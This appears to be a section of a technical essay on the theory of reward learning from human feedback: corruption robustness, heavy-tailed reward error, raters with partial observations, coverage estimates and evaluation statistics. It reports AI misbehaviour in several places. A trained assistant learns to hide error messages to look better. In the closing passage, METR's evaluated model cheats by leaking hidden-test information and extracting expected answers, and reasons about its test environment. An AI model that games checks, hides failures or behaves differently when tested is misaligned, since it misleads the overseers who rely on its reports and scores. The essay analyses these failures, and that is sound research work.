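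*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) studies fixed datasets in which an attacker can alter a fraction $q$ of the comparisons, including the responses themselves. Under the paper's strongest coverage assumption, its method fits the reward to the fraction $1-q$ of comparisons that the reward explains best and discards the rest. It then optimises the policy with an algorithm that also tolerates corrupted data.

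The regret that remains depends on coverage. If the data cover every direction in feature space, this regret is nearly proportional to $q$. Under two weaker assumptions, it is of order $\sqrt q$ or $q^{1/4}$. Cutting $q$ to a sixteenth of its value reduces the bound almost sixteenfold in the best case but only by half in the worst. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) finds the same kind of floor, which remains even with infinite data, when learners observe numerical rewards.

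Discarding poorly explained labels works against crude sabotage, such as a group of accounts that always prefer the worse answer. It wouldn't remove the flattery bias, because raters choose a flattering response over an ordinary one 57% of the time instead of 50%, so no individual label looks unusual.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

In the flattery example, the error never exceeds 0.3. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider errors that are occasionally enormous. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t>0$. They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average learned reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

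Suppose the error exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$ for $x\ge1$. Under the reference policy, errors above 10,000 occur once in $10^{12}$ responses. Another policy could produce them once in a thousand responses and otherwise behave as before. Its average learned reward would be higher by about 15, but its KL divergence would be only 0.02, so at $\beta=0.1$ the penalty would be 0.002. Unless the rare responses do great harm, the true reward would hardly change. If the error were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 could raise the average error by at most 0.2.

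The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely raise both the learned reward and the KL divergence. Even so, the usual formula for the best policy fails for a heavy-tailed reward, because it divides by the average of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ under the reference policy, which is infinite.

They prove a similar result for selecting responses whose learned reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to that of the reference policy. This happens because a very high learned reward then almost always comes from a large error, which is unrelated to the true reward.

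With light tails, the outcome can be much better. If the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. (The theorem's statement omits independence, but the paper says elsewhere that the result requires it.)

Independence is the less plausible condition. The error from flattery is bounded and therefore light-tailed, but it occurs only on mediocre responses, and strong selection ends with a true reward of 0.50. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors average zero at every quality level. True quality is normally distributed, and only middling responses have errors, which are also normally distributed but more spread out than true quality. Selecting for very high scores then returns middling responses.

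Measurements suggest that light tails are realistic for some reward models. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. If a policy used the highest-scoring sequence for 1% of its responses, its average learned reward would rise by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13.4, which is a small gain for so much divergence. But they couldn't search all sequences, and the distribution of scores is only indirect evidence about the reward model's errors.

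A developer can guarantee light tails by capping the learned reward. This is easy and does little harm if extreme scores are mostly mistakes, but if some outcomes really are extreme, the cap hides how extreme they are. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent that would ignore huge gains and losses. Similarly, the fatal drug dose from the discussion of win rates, which has a true reward of −1,000, would score no lower than the cap allows.

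Switching to the chi-squared penalty can also help. In the numerical example, the policy that produces huge errors once in a thousand responses has a coverage coefficient of about a million, so its penalty at $\beta=0.1$ would be about 50,000. The earlier argument for this penalty needs only finite-variance errors, which is a weaker condition than light tails, and it doesn't need independence, but the bias still sets the same floor.

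### Raters who don't see everything

Sometimes raters have sound values but false beliefs about what the system did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) assume that a rater sees only an observation, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. The rater's choices then follow the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards averaged over that belief. The paper proves that if comparisons are unlimited and observations depend only on what happened, standard RLHF favours the policy whose behaviour *looks* best to the rater.

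One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 1, a reported failure 0, and a hidden failure −0.2, because the user carries on unaware. When the log is blank, the rater thinks there is an 80% chance the assistant never tried, which would be worth 0.3, and a 20% chance it hid a failure.

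| Policy | How good it looks | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Report errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hide errors | 0.6 | 0.4 |

To the rater, a blank log looks worth $0.8\times0.3-0.2\times0.2=0.2$, more than a visible error. Training therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors unless the rater thinks the probability of a hidden failure is above 60%.

A suspicious rater can cause a different problem. In a second example, successful installations produce no message by default, but the assistant can print a long log that the rater would rather not read. If the rater assumes that no message means nothing happened, the assistant learns to print the log every time.

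Lang and colleagues call these failures *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*, and define both without referring to intentions. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which raters overestimate a policy's results and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate them. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to another policy if its $E^+$ is higher and it looks better to raters. It shows overjustification if its $E^-$ and its true reward are both lower than the other policy's.

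Their main theorem compares the policy that looks best with a truly optimal policy. If the first isn't truly optimal and the second doesn't look best, the first must show at least one of the two failures. This follows because a policy's apparent reward minus its true reward equals $E^+-E^-$. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent reward and a lower true reward than the optimal policy, so this difference is larger for it, which requires a higher $E^+$, a lower $E^-$, or both. The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss in true reward.

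If developers know the raters' beliefs, they can fit a reward that explains the choices given those beliefs, but more than one reward may fit. In the invented example, comparisons with blank logs show only that a blank log is worth 0.2 on average to someone with the rater's beliefs. Values of 0.3 for not trying and −0.2 for a hidden failure fit this, but so do values of 0 and 1, which would make hidden failures as good as successes. Without other evidence, no number of comparisons can rule out the second pair.

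In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the optimal policy, while a learner that knew the rater's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback had not determined the reward. They also prove a bound showing that when the feedback does determine the reward, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward. But the constant in the bound can be very large if the reward is nearly undetermined.

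Nobody can write down what a person believes about every detail of a long task. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs through features that matter to the rater, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In a well-known case, raters approved of a hand that was only in front of the ball. Developers who know that the raters believed the hand had grasped the ball can attribute the approval to grasping.

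Lang and Forré also show that the belief model doesn't have to be exact. It can be a broader model that can represent every reward and feedback pattern compatible with the true model, provided the feedback still determines the reward within the broader model. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but call this proposal preliminary.

The feedback determines the reward if the raters' beliefs across all observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. This condition fails for anything raters never notice. If they never suspect a security flaw in any program they review, their choices contain no information about how much they would mind one. Developers could point out the flaws in some programs, or collect labels only on programs raters can fully check. The second approach relies on the learned reward being right about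 programs too complex for raters to check, and the comparisons contain no evidence about that.

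## Can the guarantees be checked on a real language model?

The guarantees can be checked only in part. If responses are either right or wrong and developers have the answers, they can estimate coverage and reward error by sampling. For open-ended responses, they would need a judge they trust. Most regret bounds also contain quantities too large or too vague to yield a usable number. Developers can instead compare selected responses with ordinary ones directly, but the result applies only to prompts and raters like those in the test.

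### Coverage when answers are right or wrong

Let the true reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $p$ be the probability that the reference policy answers a given prompt correctly. A natural comparator is the reference policy restricted to correct answers. It multiplies the probability of each correct answer by $1/p$, so $\mathcal C=\mathcal C_\infty=1/p$. Developers can estimate $p$ by sampling many responses from the reference policy and computing the fraction that are correct.

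In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) drew 256 responses per problem from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The problems came from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad questions, and MATH500, an easier set. The table shows the share of problems with at least one right answer, and the share we would expect if every problem in the set had the same $p$.

| Responses per problem | Omni-MATH, measured | Omni-MATH, equal $p$ | MATH500, measured | MATH500, equal $p$ |
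|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 10.2% | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 35% | 61.0% | 82% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 82% | 82.0% | 99.9% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 99.9% | 93.0% | 100% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 100% | 96.2% | 100% |

The average $p$ on Omni-MATH suggests a coverage coefficient of about 10, but the model gave no right answer in 256 tries on 31% of the problems. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that whenever problems differ in difficulty, an estimate based on the average success rate overstates the chance of getting at least one right answer in repeated tries. The bounds apply to each prompt separately, so developers need $p$ for each prompt rather than a benchmark average.

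*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes the spread of $p$ across problems with a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. A beta distribution with parameters 0.24 and 2.1 comes within four percentage points of all five Omni-MATH measurements. Under this fit, about a quarter of the problems have a coverage coefficient above 1,000, and the average coefficient is infinite because the hardest problems dominate it. Both statements extrapolate beyond the 256 responses that Zhou drew.

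Hard problems are also the ones where $p$ is hardest to measure. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) notes that with $n$ samples, a success rate below $1/n$ will probably look like zero. It therefore uses at least 16,384 responses per problem, and up to 32,768 where right answers were scarce. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports a smaller check on a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch picked ten problems that GPT-5 had not solved and ran the model until it had made 132 attempts at each, but it solved none of them. Later models have passed the ceiling in that title. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, ten extra runs of GPT-5.4 solved 38% of the hardest tier at least once and failed all ten times on the other 62%.

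For a single problem, an unbroken run of failures gives these limits at 95% confidence:

| Failures in a row | $p$ is below | Coverage coefficient is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 4 |
| 132 | 2.2% | 45 |
| 256 | 1.2% | 86 |
| 32,768 | 0.009% | 11,000 |

A regret bound needs an upper limit on the coefficient, and a run of failures never gives one. If the model cannot solve the problem at all, the coefficient is infinite, and no amount of sampling will help.

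Coverage also changes with the model and the sampling settings. Zhou's sampler left out the least likely tokens at each step, so the measured $p$ describes the model with that setting. After reinforcement learning on checked answers, the same model solved 25.1% of Omni-MATH problems on the first try, up from 10.2%, but slightly fewer within 256 tries (68.3%, down from 69.1%). Zhou found that the losses were concentrated on problems the original model rarely solved, where the share solved within 256 tries fell by 39 percentage points. Zhou's workshop paper covers only one model family, and its counts are hard to reconcile, since it lists 654 lost problems in that group but only 201 among all problems.

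### A small reward error can be worthless

With an answer key, developers can also measure the squared error $\varepsilon^2$ by scoring responses they have checked. This error is hard to interpret without comparing it with $p$.

Suppose $p$ is 0.1% and the reward model gives every response a score of zero. Its scores are wrong only for correct answers, so $\varepsilon^2$ is only 0.001. But selecting with these scores is no better than drawing a response at random. The best bound, $\sqrt{\mathcal C}\,\varepsilon$, is also useless here, because it equals $\sqrt{1{,}000\times0.001}=1$ and regret cannot exceed 1.

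The room for improvement is $1-p$, so with constants set to 1 the bound guarantees a gain only if

$$\varepsilon^2<p\,(1-p)^2 .$$

The squared error has to be below 0.081 at $p=10\%$ and below 0.001 at $p=0.1\%$. In the second case, the reward model must do better than one that scores everything zero.

A high success rate over many samples doesn't show that selection will work. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) models the probability that the candidates include a right response separately from the probability that the scoring model picks it. Zhou's 96.2% on MATH500 is the first probability, so best-of-256 would reach it only with a perfect scorer.

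Developers need a reward model only for problems without known answers, so they have to assume that $p$ and $\varepsilon$ are about the same on those problems as on the ones with an answer key.

### Open-ended responses need a trusted judge

For a request such as "help me write to my landlord", developers would have to define a good response and find someone who recognises it reliably. If good responses are rare, even a small error rate can greatly distort the estimated coverage coefficient. Suppose one response in 1,000 is good, and the judge approves every good response but also 1% of the rest. The judge then approves 1.1% of responses, about nine in ten of them by mistake, and the estimated coefficient is 91 instead of 1,000.

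If the comparator is another language model, developers can estimate part of the coefficient without a judge by sampling the comparator's responses and computing how probable each one is under both models. Huang and colleagues allow selection methods to use the reference policy's probabilities in the same way. In practice, the ratios between the two models' probabilities are enormous for long responses. If the comparator makes each token of its own responses 5% more probable than the reference policy does, the ratio after 500 tokens is about 40 billion. The average ratio also depends heavily on rare responses that a sample will probably miss. Someone still has to judge whether the comparator is better than the reference policy, because otherwise the room for improvement is unknown.

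### Accuracy on held-out comparisons is not reward error

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons kept out of training. They report its accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives a higher reward to the response people preferred. Accuracy differs from squared error in several ways.

Accuracy does not measure the size of reward gaps. Suppose the true gap is 1 in every pair and the reward model puts it at 3. The model's accuracy is 73%, the same as that of the true reward. The average log loss does reveal the mistake, because it is 0.86 instead of 0.58. But developers can recognise 0.58 as the best possible value only if they know how noisy the labels are, for example because several people labelled the same pairs. Sriraman and Block note that even under the Bradley–Terry model, the tightest bound relating squared error to pairwise error grows exponentially with the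 largest reward.

Accuracy doesn't measure pairwise error either, because labelers sometimes choose the worse response. If they choose the better one 84% of the time, as agreement among InstructGPT's labelers roughly suggests, a perfect reward model disagrees with 16% of the labels. The simple guarantee for win rate fails once pairwise error exceeds 8.3%, so a developer who used the raw disagreement rate as the pairwise error would get no guarantee even for a perfect reward model. Errors that labelers share make the disagreement rate understate pairwise error, because a reward model that copies those errors agrees with the labels.

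The choice of test pairs also matters, because the theorems concern pairs from the reference policy, while a test set may contain responses from other models. Even a test on pairs from the reference policy can easily miss rare errors. In the three-group example, one response in 10,000 is bad but gets the top score. A test with 1,000 pairs has only an 18% chance of including a bad response, while best-of-10,000 returns one 63% of the time.

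Huang and colleagues used each of two reward models to select the best of 8,192 responses from Phi-3-Mini. On grade-school mathematics, the relative gains in accuracy were similar, at 13% with ARMO-RM and 12% with LLAMA-RM. On competition mathematics, they were 22% with ARMO-RM and 42% with LLAMA-RM. No single score for each reward model could predict both results, so a developer has to test a reward model on a particular task to know how it will perform there.

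### Putting numbers into a bound

Zhu and colleagues' regret bound for pessimistic maximum likelihood depends on the number of features, the largest possible reward gap, a coverage factor and a universal constant whose value the paper does not state. An example calculation could use 4,096 features (a typical last-layer width for a seven-billion-parameter model), a million comparisons, 95% confidence, and a value of 1 for both the constant and the coverage factor.

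| Largest reward gap | Regret bound | Comparisons needed for a bound of one tenth of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 42 million |
| 5 | 19 | 1.5 billion |
| 10 | 2,800 | 8 trillion |

Regret can't exceed the largest gap, so only the first row gives a useful bound. Most of the growth comes from the exponential factor in the Bradley–Terry analysis. If the unstated constant were 10, the first row's bound would be useless too.

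This calculation also assumes that the features are fixed. Zhu and colleagues note that InstructGPT's features could change while the reward model was being fitted. Theorems that don't use features usually contain $\log|\Pi|$ instead, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies considered. If we count every setting of seven billion 16-bit weights as a policy, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 78 billion, so $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$ stays above 1 until $n$ passes 78 billion comparisons. The networks that training could produce may be a much smaller class, but nobody knows its size.

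Comparing methods by their bounds can rank them in the wrong order. Fitting whole rankings is more accurate in large samples than splitting them into pairs. But for rankings of nine responses and a largest gap of 5, Zhu and colleagues' bound for whole rankings is about 12,000 times their bound for pairs, if the unstated constants are equal. They say the bound for whole rankings is probably loose.

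The lower bound on best-of-$N$'s win rate against a single draw, $\frac N{N+1}-N\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$, has no hidden constants. Developers can estimate the pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ on pairs from the reference policy if they have a judge who always identifies the better response. Suppose the reward model misranks 5% of the sampled pairs. With 1,000 pairs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error is 8.9%, which is too high to guarantee a win rate above 50% for any $N$. With 10,000 pairs, the limit is 6.2%, which guarantees best-of-3 a win rate of at least 56%. But developers with such a judge could also measure the win rate directly.

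### Comparing the responses directly

A developer can compare the selection method directly with the reference policy on $n$ prompts drawn at random from those that users send. For each prompt, the developer generates one response with each method. A rater sees the two responses in random order and picks the one they prefer, or calls a tie, which counts as half a win for each. Every comparison needs a new prompt, new responses and a new rater. This test requires no reward model, coverage coefficient or assumption about how choices depend on rewards.

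Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed win rate can exceed the true one by luck. The chance that it does so by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\log 20}{2n}},$$

which is 0.039 for $n=1{,}000$. If the selection method wins 55% of 1,000 comparisons, its true win rate is above 51.1% at 95% confidence. An exact binomial calculation, which applies if there are no ties, raises this to just over 52%.

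Smaller improvements take more comparisons to detect. Showing that the win rate is above 50% takes about 600 comparisons if the observed rate is 55%, about 3,700 if it is 52%, and about 15,000 if it is 51%. These are ordinary annotation budgets, whereas the regret bound above required millions or billions of comparisons.

The calculation is invalid if developers also use the test to choose the method. Suppose they try 20 values of $N$ on the same prompts and report the best, which won 55% of 1,000 comparisons. Correcting for the 20 values tried raises $t$ to 0.055 and lowers the certified win rate to 49.5%. They should choose $N$ on one set of prompts and test it on another.

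Reusing raters causes a similar problem. If 20 people with different tastes each make 50 comparisons, the test may contain little more information about the wider population than 20 independent results would. Treating each rater's average as one result gives $t=0.27$. The 1,000 comparisons can still show what these 20 people prefer.

Even a perfect test measures only an average preference. A win rate of 55% could mean that selection has a small advantage on every prompt, or that it always wins on 55% of prompts and always loses on the rest. The test doesn't measure how much better or worse the responses are, and any bias that raters share affects its result just as it affects the learned reward.

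### Rare failures and unfamiliar prompts

Suppose a developer checks 1,000 responses and finds no severe failures. The developer can then be 95% confident that the severe failure rate is below 0.3%, but a system that answers a million prompts a day could still have nearly 3,000 severe failures daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need to check about three million responses and find no severe failures.

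For best-of-$N$, developers can test the reference policy instead. Selection makes each response at most $N$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy. So if the reference policy fails less than once in a million responses, best-of-100 fails less than once in 10,000, whatever reward model it uses. This assumes that the mix of prompts is the same in testing and in use, and that testers recognise every failure.

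Kazdan and colleagues try to predict rare behaviour from smaller samples. They fit the beta distribution to counts of successes and failures, and draw more samples for the prompts where the behaviour is rarest. They gave each method 10,000 samples in total and compared its predictions with results from 10,000 samples per problem. Their method's predictions were much closer than those of earlier methods, which extended a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Such a line can mislead because the trend may change between the first hundred attempts and the next ten thousand.

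The method assumes that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. This fits a user who resends the same prompt, but not an attacker who reads each refusal and rewrites the request.

These calculations don't cover prompts that the test left out. If 1% of real prompts are of an untested kind, a certified win rate of 51.1% on the others still guarantees 50.6% overall, even if selection loses every comparison on the untested kind. The average therefore changes little, but it doesn't show how selection affects the people who send those prompts. If the prompts are about drug doses, the losses on them may matter more than all the gains on the others.

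### What changes when a task has several steps

A coding assistant may run 50 commands before it finishes, and each result affects what it does next. Some theorems cover such tasks. Zhu and colleagues extend theirs to raters who compare two complete *trajectories*, or sequences of situations and actions, and choose by total reward. The regret bound keeps its form but becomes weaker in three ways.

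The first is the reward range. If rewards can differ by 1 at each step, totals over ten steps can differ by 10, and the exponential factor multiplies the number of comparisons by about 19 million. The lemma as printed does not show this increase, because its formula for the slope of the logistic function lacks the term that grows with the reward range. According to the paper, the result reduces to the one-step lemma when there is only one step, but this is true only if the term is included.

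The theorem also requires developers to know the *transition probabilities*, meaning how likely each next situation is after each action. For a chatbot, they would need to know how users will reply to anything it might write. For an assistant with tools, they would also need to know the contents of every file and web page it might open.

Coverage also gets worse. If a good action has probability one half at each of 20 steps, the reference policy completes a good trajectory about once in a million attempts, so $\mathcal C\approx1{,}000{,}000$. As described earlier, theorems based on per-step coverage help little when the situation includes the whole history.

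Zhu and colleagues also consider raters who compare single actions. The exponential factor then depends on the range of action values, which need not equal the sum of the ranges over steps. But raters have to judge each action by its value, meaning the total reward it would earn if every later action were optimal. Pessimism is also hard to apply when the data cover some directions poorly, because the comparisons give confidence limits only for the optimal continuation, not for the policies under consideration.

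If developers can restart the task, they can avoid some of this by running the assistant $N$ times in identical copies of the environment and treating each complete run as one response. The best-of-$N$ theorems then apply, with the coverage coefficient of complete runs. This works for repairing a program in a sandbox, but not for a conversation with a live user or an email the assistant has already sent.

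### When the scoring rule decides the result

Long tasks also make it harder to say what counts as success. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks (METR, 2026). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time, called its *50% time horizon*.

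GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in more runs than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
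|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The model and its runs are the same in every row, yet the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this requirement did not change its conclusions.

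A bandit theorem treats the scoring rule as the true reward, so its guarantees depend on that rule. Suppose an automatic checker passes 10% of an assistant's runs, but four in five of those cheated. The measured coverage coefficient is 10, but the coefficient for honest solutions is 50, because only 2% of runs pass without cheating. If the developer draws many runs and returns one that passes, that run will have cheated 80% of the time. The checker would still record almost perfect success, and a regret bound that used its verdicts as the true reward would also imply almost perfect success.

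Even when a model doesn't cheat, its score can measure something other than what the test's designers intended. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a mathematics problem that no model had solved before. It had apparently found a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about, which let it skip much of the intended work. The answer was right, but it was weaker evidence of mathematical ability than the author had planned.

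METR's standard rule also depends on detecting cheating, because any cheating it missed counted as success. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ outside the test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason extensively about the evaluation environment. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the policy being tested differs from the one users get, even with fresh prompts and independent raters.
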